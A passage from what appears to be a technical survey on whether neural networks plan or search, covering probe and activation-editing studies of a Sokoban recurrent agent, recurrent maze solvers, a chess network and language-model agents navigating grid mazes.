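To test whether the walking itself mattered, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced each of 13,702 cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In 82% of cases, the agent did not start another cycle for at least as long as the original had lasted. In at least 60% of levels, it then went through exactly the same positions as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps. The agent therefore benefited mostly from the extra time rather than the movement.

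The decoded plan also improves faster during cycles. The F1 score of the probe for box directions rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 points at comparable moments in levels without cycles. Part of this difference may come from level difficulty, since an agent probably cycles more in hard levels, where its first plan is worse and has more room to improve.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the DRC paces to get time to think. Training could produce this habit by reinforcing pacing in episodes where the agent went on to solve the level. But an agent whose plan keeps changing would also walk back and forth, even if training had never favoured delay. In a level with two equally good routes, the DRC took three steps right, then came back and went left, which gained it nothing. A probe for detecting cycles worked poorly, so the network may not represent pacing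 as such.

The group also trained a variant in which standing still carries a smaller penalty than moving. Every step is still penalized, so waiting helps only if it improves later play. The variant helps distinguish between the two explanations for pacing, because an agent that benefits from delay can now reduce its penalty by standing still, while one that is wavering between two routes would still walk between them.

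### How far information can travel

A network may also need time because information about a distant wall has not reached the squares where it matters. If convolution were the only connection between squares in the DRC, information could travel only one square per layer update, and a wall d squares away could not affect a square in fewer than

$$T = \lceil d/U \rceil$$

time steps, where U is the number of layer updates per time step and the brackets mean rounding up. DRC(3,3) makes nine updates per step, and DRC(1,1) makes one.

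On the example grid, the wall at (5,4) is three squares from (2,4), so information about it reaches (2,4) after three updates. Working out the detour takes longer. If the network passes a count of moves from cell to cell, as value iteration does, it needs nine updates before the values around (2,4) favour turning. DRC(3,3) could make these updates within its first time step. DRC(1,1) would need nine time steps, so it would have to wait for eight before moving. An experimenter who saw it turn correctly only after a wait might conclude that it had used the time to compare routes, when the wait had only given the signal time to reach (2,4).

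Several connections in the DRC loosen this limit. The rebuilt network's encoder gives each square information from a 7×7 block before the first tick, and the small network that chooses the action reads all the squares of the top layer at once. The most important connection is pooling. After each tick, the network takes the largest and the average value of each of a layer's 32 outputs over the whole board, mixes these numbers, and sends the result to every square at the next tick. If one output marks blocked corridors, every square can receive a signal that there is one somewhere on the board, but not its position, so details still have to travel from square to square. When Guez and colleagues removed pooling, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

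The limit on how fast information can cross the board explains little of the DRC(3,3)'s gain from waiting. Opposite corners of the 8×8 board are seven squares apart, so even without pooling, the first nine updates can carry the position of every wall to every square. Six thinking steps add 54 more updates, which the network may well need to work out routes, because half of the solutions to its training levels take 30 moves or more.

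### Maze solvers that run for longer

Maze-solving networks are the clearest case of a network that improves with extra time without comparing routes. Several groups have trained recurrent networks to turn a picture of a maze, with the start and end marked, into a picture of the path. The network repeats one block of layers with the same weights, and the experimenter can run it for more repetitions than in training. It learns from solved examples instead of rewards, and it never moves through the maze.

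*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows the output of such a network after each repetition. In one example, the network had marked two routes from one end of the maze by the fourth repetition. It then strengthened one and erased the other until the picture was correct at the seventh, which looks like a comparison of the two routes. At the ninth, a few pixels were wrong again. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports that a network trained only on 9×9 mazes with 30 repetitions solved an "extreme" maze when it ran for 10,000.

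*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these networks more widely. Both had trained on 9×9 mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59, and running it for 3,000 repetitions instead of 1,000 made no difference. DT-Net looks like an excellent planner by the thinking-time test.

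But these mazes contained no loops, so there was only one path between any two cells and no routes to compare. Filling in dead ends solves every such maze, and larger mazes need more passes because their dead ends are longer. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, DT-Net's accuracy fell sharply, and running it for more than 30 repetitions didn't change its answers. It tended to leave whole loops in the path it drew, as dead-end filling does, and its output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes. On the example grid, dead-end filling removes the pocket but leaves both ways round the walls, and running it longer would never eliminate either one.

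The networks' behaviour does not perfectly match dead-end filling, which works wherever the start is. In 9×9 mazes where the start could have more than one open neighbour, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's to 94%. More repetitions did not fix this either. Retraining with even a small share of looped mazes greatly improved performance on loops, though Knutson and colleagues could not identify what the retrained networks had learned.

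DT-Net therefore shows that a network following something close to a local rule can need more time for larger problems and solve them by running for longer. So the DRC's improvement with extra thinking time is not good evidence of search, and neither is the link between that improvement and solution length.

It is also hard to tell from a network's activity whether it has finished. PI-Net's internal state settled, but DT-Net's sometimes alternated endlessly between two states, including on a maze that it solved correctly, so continuing activity doesn't mean that a network is still comparing routes. Settling doesn't mean that it has found a route either, because the networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* also tended to settle when their input was random noise.

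The DRC gains much less from long waits than DT-Net does. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested it on 23 collections of Sokoban levels, many of them larger than its training levels, with up to 128 thinking steps. Where waiting helped, two to four steps were usually enough. One level needed 128 steps, but its collection had only 40 levels, and the researchers report the best of several waiting times, so that success could be luck. In a family of levels with zigzag lanes, the DRC solved boards up to 15×15 and failed on anything larger. It pushed boxes through some lanes but did not find the whole route.

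### When deliberation pays

An agent that can plan may still gain nothing from extra thinking time. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) studied this in *When to Plan*, using an agent with a built-in planner. At each decision, the agent either makes one move with a reactive policy or uses A\* to produce a short, medium or long plan and carries it out. Each move takes 1 unit of time, and planning k moves ahead takes another 0.5k units.

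On the example grid, planning the whole shortest route and following it would take 10 + 5 = 15 units. The wall follower walks into the pocket and out again, but it needs only 14 moves and no planning, so it arrives sooner despite taking a longer route. Planning is worth the time for a distance-greedy agent, which otherwise never arrives.

Labiosa and Hanna trained the reactive policy on half of the tasks, then trained a second network to choose between reacting and planning. The second network's inputs were the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices. In a small version of Sokoban, the combined agent took 24.3 units of time on average, compared with 133.0 for always reacting and 44.7 for the best fixed planning length. In a maze task, the corresponding averages were 19.3, 56.2 and 24.5. In both, the agent reacted in about half of its decisions and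 mostly made long plans in the rest.

How often the agent planned depended on the conditions. When the reactive policy had trained on all the tasks, the agent stopped planning altogether. When the penalty for planning rose, the agent reacted more often, even where this led to worse moves. When about one in ten moves did not go as intended, it made far fewer long plans, since a long plan is likely to fail partway through. In another experiment, the agent gradually switched from planning to reacting as the reactive policy learned from the planner's moves.

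The DRC's training may have followed a similar course. Its gain from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network's heuristics improved and it learned to pace back and forth when it needed time. A small gain late in training could therefore mean that the agent no longer needs to think about those levels, or that it already takes time to think without being given extra steps.

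The rewards also discourage waiting on easy levels. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6 points. The DRC already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so even if waiting let it solve all the rest, and each additional solution added 20 points (a generous estimate), the average benefit would be only 0.14 points. On medium levels, a gain of 4.7 percentage points would add up to 0.94 points by the same calculation. An experimenter should therefore look for an effect of thinking time on unfamiliar levels where mistakes greatly reduce the reward, and should not treat its absence on easy levels as evidence that the agent can't plan.

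### Controls that would separate the explanations

The first control is to let the network wait on an unrelated board and then switch to the real level. If it improves as much as usual, the wait was only a warm-up. If the improvement disappears, the network normally uses the wait to compute something about the level. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* used a related change, moving the start and end of the maze closer together after 50 repetitions.

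The second control adds false leads, routes that look promising but fail late. The experimenter keeps the board size, solution length and depth of the dead ends the same, and measures how much longer the network needs. The third control gives the network a route that works but is longer than necessary. In the reversed obstacle test, for example, the agent has practised a lower route of 12 moves when an upper route of 10 opens. The experimenter then extends the wait to see whether the agent changes its choice.

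| What happens during the wait | Wait on an unrelated board | More false leads, same solution length | A longer route already works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory settles | keeps the gain if it only needs a warm-up | needs no extra time | switches only if the pattern reflects distance |
| One plan is repaired | loses the gain | needs more time if the plan follows the false leads | keeps the longer route |
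| Alternatives are compared | loses the gain | needs more time if it checks them one by one | switches to the shorter route |

If a network needs more time for each false lead and also switches to the shorter route, that would be good evidence that it compares routes. Switching without needing more time would be ambiguous, because the network could be comparing all the routes in parallel or spreading a count of distances from the goal. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the network's memory holds more than one complete route at once, and whether it also records how good each one is.

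## Do the networks that form plans also search?

A network that compares routes should hold at least two alternative routes in memory at once, with some record of how good each one is. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for both in the DRC(3,3), the recurrent Sokoban network, and found neither. They concluded, with what they call low confidence, that the network has a plan but doesn't search. At about the same time, Bush and colleagues trained their own copy and saw routes grow from boxes and from targets until the ends met. They likened this to a parallel form of bidirectional search. A later study of the network's weights explains much of what both groups saw.

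### A plan without a search

For Taufeeque and colleagues, a network "causally represents" a plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model m, such as a linear probe, can read the plan from the network's activations:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

Here z_t is the agent's current activations, s_k is a state it might reach later, and a_k is the action it will take there. If an experimenter edits z_t, the agent's later actions still match what m decodes from the edited activations.

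To search, a network must also form alternative plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, though it may evaluate them with rough heuristics. If an agent marks the route through row 6 out of habit, and this marking causes it to take that route, the agent represents a plan but doesn't search.

By this definition, search requires alternatives, such as two routes for the same box. Routes that grow in parallel are not necessarily evidence of search, because every box in Sokoban needs its own route, and four routes that grow during the same tick may all belong to one plan. The maps that Bush and colleagues decoded were poorly suited to showing alternatives, because their probe picks a single label for each square. If the network's memory represented pushing a box up slightly more strongly than pushing it right, the map would show only the up arrow. Their evidence of evaluation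 therefore came from routes that appeared one after another, which a network that repairs a single plan would also produce.

### What the probes found

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes on the hardest set of Sokoban levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Each probe read the memory of all three layers together for each square. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the probe for the agent's own directions reached 72.3.

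To test whether the network uses this information, they edited its activations as little as possible:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

The vector h holds the activations at a square, p holds the probe's weights for the desired direction, and α is the score the experimenters want that direction to have. If the score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds 25. If the score is already above α, the edit leaves it unchanged. The experimenters also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

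Edits to the box directions changed the agent's move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The paper suggests that many of the failures occurred because the new push would have trapped a box against a wall, and the network avoided it. It therefore adds a best-case measure, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without trapping the box. The success rate on this measure was 82.5%. The increase is less impressive than it looks, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of cases.

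Edits to the agent's directions worked far less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best. Another probe predicted which box the agent would move next, with an F1 score of 74.2, but editing that information changed the move in only 5.5% of cases. Information can therefore be easy to read from a network's memory without much affecting what the agent does.

The low figure for agent directions is compatible with the results of Bush and colleagues, whose edits reliably sent the agent down another path. Those edits blocked the shorter of only two paths, at every step, in handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time in ordinary hard levels, where the positions of the boxes largely determine where the agent has to walk. Their agent-direction edits did work in a simple level with one box and two equally good paths. Together, the results suggest that the network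 plans mainly in terms of box movements.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network attaches a separate value to each plan. They trained a probe to read the network's own estimate of future reward and inspected its readings from single squares, which accounted for between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer. When the probe read a whole layer, it accounted for at least 97.7%, but they think it was probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on. That count almost determines the reward because every step carries the same penalty.

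This is weak evidence against search. The probe learned to read only the value of the current state, and the network might represent the values of other routes differently. The other negative result from Taufeeque and colleagues, the weak relation with the work done by A\*, does not rule out search either. They acknowledge that the rest of their evidence fits search as well as it fits gradual repair of one plan.

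Readable plans also appeared in networks with less time to compute. In the DRC(1,1), which updates its memory once per move, the box-direction probe scored 72.3 and was worst at predicting distant moves. In a ResNet, the probe scored 84.5 when given all the layers together. The ResNet has to rebuild its plan from the board at every step, and the plan improves from the early layers to the middle ones.

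### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the network's weights instead of using probes. All four of its authors had worked on the earlier study that found no search, and one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also co-wrote the paper with Bush and colleagues.

The three layers together output 96 numbers for each square. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a grid called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as "path channels". Twenty of them record where boxes will go, ten record where the agent will go, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, high activation on a square means that a box on that square will later move right. The remaining 37 channels mostly mark targets or the agent's next action, or have no clear meaning.

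Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

Routes form through the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square. The process has five parts.

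1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** One kernel copies activation in the "box right" channel a square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another copies it a square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to another direction's channel, so routes run straight until something stops them and then turn.
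3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and other boxes add negative activation, which cancels any extension into them.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels also copy negative activation, so a failure at one end of a route travels back along it.
5. **Competing.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest.

Suppose the example grid is a Sokoban level with a box at (2,4) and its target at (7,4). In an idealised version of this process, activation in the "box right" channel spreads from (2,4) through (3,4) to (4,4). The wall at (5,4) then produces negative activation, which spreads back through the same cells and weakens "right" at (2,4). The "up" or "down" channel can then become the strongest there, so the planned route leaves the pocket before the box has moved.

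### One blocked route

The researchers traced a real case in a 20×20 level, where one chain grew forward from the box and another backward from the target. At a junction they call D1, the backward chain could continue straight up or turn left. Because this chain traces the box's path in reverse, going up used the "box down" channel and turning left used the "box right" channel. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so "down" suppressed "right" and the chain continued upward.

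The chain hit a wall at D2, turned, and hit another at D3. Strong negative activation then appeared in the "box right" channel at D3 and spread back towards D2. This weakened "down" at D1, and "right", previously the weaker option there, became active. The chain grew along the new route until it met the one coming from the box. By step 28, the network had a correct route.

To check that the negative activation caused the change, the researchers forced the activation on the wall squares near D3 to be positive. The network then kept the blocked route, and its plan ran through the wall.

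They repeated the edit in 512 levels. In each case, part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation has other uses in those channels, such as in the competition between directions. The larger test matters because the D1 level was chosen to make the mechanism visible.

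### Testing the mechanism

If path channels store the plan, the network should do badly when it can't carry their contents from one step to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tests this by setting a channel's previous activation to zero and recomputing it from the preceding observation alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

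Part of this difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also tested random sets of 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the same number of other channels. However, the test measures what the network needs to remember, so it could show little effect for an essential channel that recomputes its contents at every step.

The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes.

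| What the researchers edited | Moves changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box directions | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent directions | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels pass on a decision the network has already made. A purely reactive network would presumably have similar channels just before its output. For boxes, the path channels barely improve on the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement for the agent's movements is much larger, which suggests the earlier probe relied partly on channels that only correlate with the agent's path.

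The mechanism also explains a failure on large boards. The network trained on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls. It solved the level with the blocked route at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40, because activation faded as the routes grew longer. When the researchers strengthened the kernels that maintain the network's memory, it solved the level at 40×40, and the largest zigzag level it could solve rose from 15×15 to 25×25. The paper's main text gives the multiplier for the weights as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and describes a run with 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably right.

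This success supports the idea that fading activation limits the length of a plan. It is weaker evidence for the precise role of the path channels, because strengthening only their kernels worked less well.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar parts. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most had clear inhibition between directions. In the original network, the pattern of inhibition was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Training this design for reward alone therefore seems to produce the mechanism reliably, though a network without a grid-shaped memory might learn something quite different.

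### Do pruning and competition amount to evaluation?

At D1, the network dropped a route because the box would have hit a wall much later. The extension kernels predict where each push would take the box, and the negative activation carries the bad result back to the point of choice. When the researchers removed that signal, the network kept the bad route. The network therefore evaluated its plan, if evaluating a plan means predicting where it leads and rejecting it when the result is bad.

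The network can also represent two competing plans at the same time. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, one starting down and the other right, both routes were visible in the path channels at first. Within about two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The earlier study had found no sign of simultaneous plans, but this experiment did, at least in a level built for the purpose.

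The main counterargument is that a route's activation doesn't measure how good the route is. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, and the network chose the longer one because it arrived with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally picks short routes because they connect first. This may also explain why the network sometimes kept its longer, already complete route when Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut.

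But breadth-first search counts as search, and it has no measure of quality either. It returns the first route to reach the goal, so it too could return the wrong one if it started with a long route already nearly built. The experiment rules out a network that adds up a score for each route and compares the totals, but not one that extends several routes at once and picks the first to reach the goal.

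A more serious difficulty is that the network may be checking only whether a route is possible. The rule that fills in dead ends does this without comparing routes. The DRC goes further than that rule, because its competition would settle on one of the two ways round the walls on the example grid, but the choice might depend only on a slight bias in the weights. In the level with two equal routes, such a bias gave "down" an advantage over "right".

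*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the DRC does search. It compares the activations to a learned value for each action, though it notes that the activations don't fall as a route gets longer. It also calls the DRC a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The narrower claim that the network searches seems right for the routes of single boxes. The network generates partial routes, rejects those that run into obstacles, and selects among the rest. That meets the definition of search if "evaluating outcomes" can mean checking whether a route gets through.

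For whole levels, where the boxes can block one another, the case for search is much weaker. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. A small change to an obstacle's shape can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent try endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. An agent that reliably compared complete solutions would have rejected that plan because it could never solve the level.

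More evidence on whether the network searches could come from a level where one box has two routes of equal length, one of which would trap a second box. Both routes work for the first box, so checking feasibility for that box alone gives no reason to prefer either. If the bad route lost activation before anything moved, but kept it when the experimenter removed the second box, then the competition between routes would have responded to a consequence for the whole level. The experimenter would need many such levels, with the second box trapped in different ways, to guard against the possibility that the network had learned a rule for one familiar arrangement.

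### Look-ahead in a chess network

Similar evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through components called attention heads. It learned by imitating the results of tree search, much like the imitator in the thought experiment by Guez and colleagues.

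The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They ran the network on a slightly altered version of each position, copied one square's activations from that run into its run on the original position, and measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell. Replacing one later layer's activations for the square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential of the other squares reduced them by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

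This is good evidence that the network uses predictions about future moves, but it concerns a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to positions with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so the network seems to process later moves from both lines. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so when only two moves are likely, anything that weakens one will tend to favour the other, even if the network never compares them. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' turns. He concedes that the results can't distinguish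 true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can also look ahead and then not use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favored the correct move at a middle layer but switched to another, usually quieter, move by the final layer. It showed the signs of look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues in these puzzles too. When the researchers pushed its activations away from its preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. If a maze network worked this way, it could find the detour in its middle layers and still take the wrong turn at a diagnostic cell.

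## How the tests apply to language model agents

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. To use one as an agent, an experimenter describes the maze in a prompt, has the model reply with a move, and repeats this with the updated maze. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. On the example grid, such a model could write that going right from (2,4) ends at (4,4), that the route over the top takes 10 moves in all, and that it will therefore turn up. The agent then has three places to search:

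- In its written reasoning, it can list routes and reject those that fail.
- In its activations, it can compare routes without writing them down, as the Sokoban network may do.
- In the environment, it can walk into the pocket, find no way through and walk out again.

The first two count as planning if the agent predicts where the routes lead. Search in the environment doesn't have to involve prediction, because the agent discovers where a route leads by taking it. Such search also fails where moves can't be undone, as in Sokoban.

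Search is easiest to observe when a model writes it out as text. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and found that they converted each picture into a text grid, then listed paths step by step in words. This took thousands of tokens, and the models gave up when a path was too long to work out within their token budget. The token budget therefore limits how much a model can search, as the number of thinking steps does for a Sokoban network.

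A written comparison of routes is evidence of planning only if the agent's move depends on it. An experimenter can check this by editing the text, for example by adding a false statement that a wall blocks the upper route, and having the agent continue from there. If the agent makes the same move whatever the text contains, something else determines the move.

### A language model on fully visible grids

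In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They showed it the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and asked it for the shortest route. The model reasoned briefly and then chose one move at a time.

The grids had five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated 10 grids for each combination and ran the model 10 times on each grid, 3,000 runs in total. They stopped each run once the agent had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path required. Their main measure was the percentage of moves that lay on a shortest path from the agent's current cell.

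| Grid size | Optimal moves | Wall density | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100.0% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Some of this decline may be due to limited reasoning. The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because otherwise it did not finish on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

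They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference over 300 pairs of grids, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on one orientation. This result doesn't distinguish planning from greed, since a distance-greedy agent has no preferred direction either. A habit such as always turning right at a fork could also go undetected, because it would help on some random grids and hurt on others.

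### How a distance-greedy agent would do

Arghal and colleagues compared the model with an optimal planner but not with a greedy agent. At density 0 there are no walls, so every move that greedily reduces the distance to the goal is optimal, and the model's perfect score there is no evidence of planning.

At density 1, the greedy agent's chance of reaching the goal can be calculated for the smallest grids. A 7×7 maze, counting its outer walls, has nine rooms in a 3×3 pattern, with exactly one route between any two rooms. There are 192 such mazes. If each is equally likely, the start and goal are in opposite corners, and the agent chooses at random between equally good moves, it reaches the goal with probability 89/192, or about 46%. It fails when the only route leads away from the goal at some point, or when two passages both lead nearer and it takes the wrong one.

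A greedy agent looks better when scored by its percentage of optimal moves. If it has to keep moving, it steps out of its dead end and back in, so every second move is optimal. On the example grid, 7 of its 15 moves before the cut-off would be optimal, although it would never reach the goal. In the nine-room mazes, at most two thirds of the moves in a failed run can be optimal. Since 54% of the greedy agent's runs fail, its average can't exceed 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.67 ≈ 82%.

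GPT-OSS-20B did better than that on the small 7×7 mazes, averaging 97.3% over six densities. It must have scored at least 6 × 97.3 − 500 ≈ 84% at density 1, even if it scored 100% at the other five. If the study's mazes resemble those in the calculation, greedily reducing the distance to the goal would not by itself explain its moves at density 1.

The model's results on the larger mazes are much weaker evidence that it plans. By the same arithmetic, it scored at least 71% on the 9×9 mazes. Since it averaged 66.6% over all five sizes, its average over the three largest was at most about 59%. A greedy agent would rarely finish these mazes, but it would probably still score a little over half. The researchers also say they capped the length of runs because the model sometimes moved back and forth between the same cells. A trapped greedy agent does this, but an agent that planned a different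 route at each move could do it too. The model's moves at diagnostic cells would be more informative than an average over all cells.

### Useful and useless keys

In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. The model succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The prompt told the model to go to the key, then to the door, then to the goal, so it had to find its way between them but didn't have to work out the order. Its success looks like planning with a subgoal because the agent may have to move away from the goal to get the key, but the prompt had already supplied that subgoal.

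When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model reached the goal in about 99% of runs but still collected the key in 17%. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. At most two of the four directions bring an agent nearer to a given cell, so the 75% suggests that the key attracted the model.

A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent that compares routes by length could choose either, so this preference is compatible with planning. The detours to the useless key are harder to explain if the model was planning the shortest route, but it may have been planning for a different goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

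### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations just before and just after its written reasoning. They trained one set to reconstruct the grid. Before reasoning, a small nonlinear network identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7% on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions on average, but they missed many walls. After reasoning, map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

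A second set of probes predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that a probe could not use its prediction for one move to predict the next. The best probe predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%, but for sequences of five or more moves it did worse after reasoning.

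Random guessing is a weak baseline, since it would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time. If the route never turned back, a probe that detected only which two directions led towards the goal, and picked between them at random, would be right in 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of cases. Information about the goal's general direction could therefore account for a good part of the result.

The researchers infer that as the model reasons, its activations represent less of the wider map and more of the next move. Another possible explanation is that a language model can look back at its own text, so once it has written down a route, it doesn't need to keep that route in its activations at the end of the text, where the probes are applied. The probes also miss information that is present. By the end of the reasoning, the model's next move is almost certain, yet the best probe predicts it in only two thirds of cases.

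On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map, which the researchers take as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But the distance-greedy move also looks optimal on a map that is missing most of its walls. If the decoded map of the example grid lacked the wall at (5,4), going right from (2,4) would look sensible on that map, but a greedy agent would make the same move using the true map.

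The researchers copied activations from a run in which the agent or goal stood elsewhere. Copying them into one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying them into all layers always did. Replacing the activations for the whole grid in every layer is much like showing the model a different grid, so this test doesn't show whether the model was following a plan. The Sokoban edits by Bush and colleagues are much stronger evidence of planning, because they changed a particular route and the agent followed the new one.

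### Searching by moving

Arghal and colleagues also tested agents on grids where fog hid the cells the agent had not yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort didn't help. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking did not run into walls, but it still retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The models' reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current cell and rarely about earlier moves, although the prompt contained the full history.

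In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could learn to use that history. Their maze is a hidden tree in which every branching point has the same number of branches and one of the end points is the goal. The agent sees only where it is and what it has done so far, and gets a reward only at the goal. Two attention heads, which look up earlier parts of the history, are enough to search the tree.

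1. One head finds the branches that the agent has already tried from its present position and lowers their scores.
2. The other raises the score for going back up at a wrong end point and lowers it at a branching point.
3. Once the agent has tried every branch from a point, the first head has lowered all their scores so far that going back up wins.

Yang and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another, from reward alone if it trains first on trees with one level of branches and then on trees with two. After the first stage, it backs up from wrong end points but doesn't reliably back up from a branching point after trying all its branches. Its success rate on a tree with l levels and k branches at each branching point is then at most proportional to 1/k^(l−1), so with three branches, each extra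 level cuts that limit to a third of its previous value. After the second stage, it almost always succeeds on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth that affects how thorough the training must be. Yang and colleagues tested it in simulations on trees with three branches at each branching point and up to four levels.

This is search in the ordinary sense, but not planning as defined here, because the agent never predicts where an untried branch leads. It follows a fixed rule based on what it has already tried, and on the example grid such a rule could take it into the pocket even when the whole board is visible. If the goal is more often down some branches than others, training with discounted rewards favours trying the likelier branches first, but that order is a learned preference too. The rule is also easier to learn in the training task than in an ordinary maze, because repeating a move from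 the same place ends the episode.

Ordinary language models may not have learned this rule. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) had models choose each move from the history of their moves and observations. None of the tested models beat a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger. They included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and the paper leaves open whether stronger models would do better.

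### Exploring first, then taking the test

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separated learning how a world works from using that knowledge. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with different rules. An agent first explores a world without rewards, for as long as it likes, and may reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks:

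- filling in a hidden part of the final picture in a sequence
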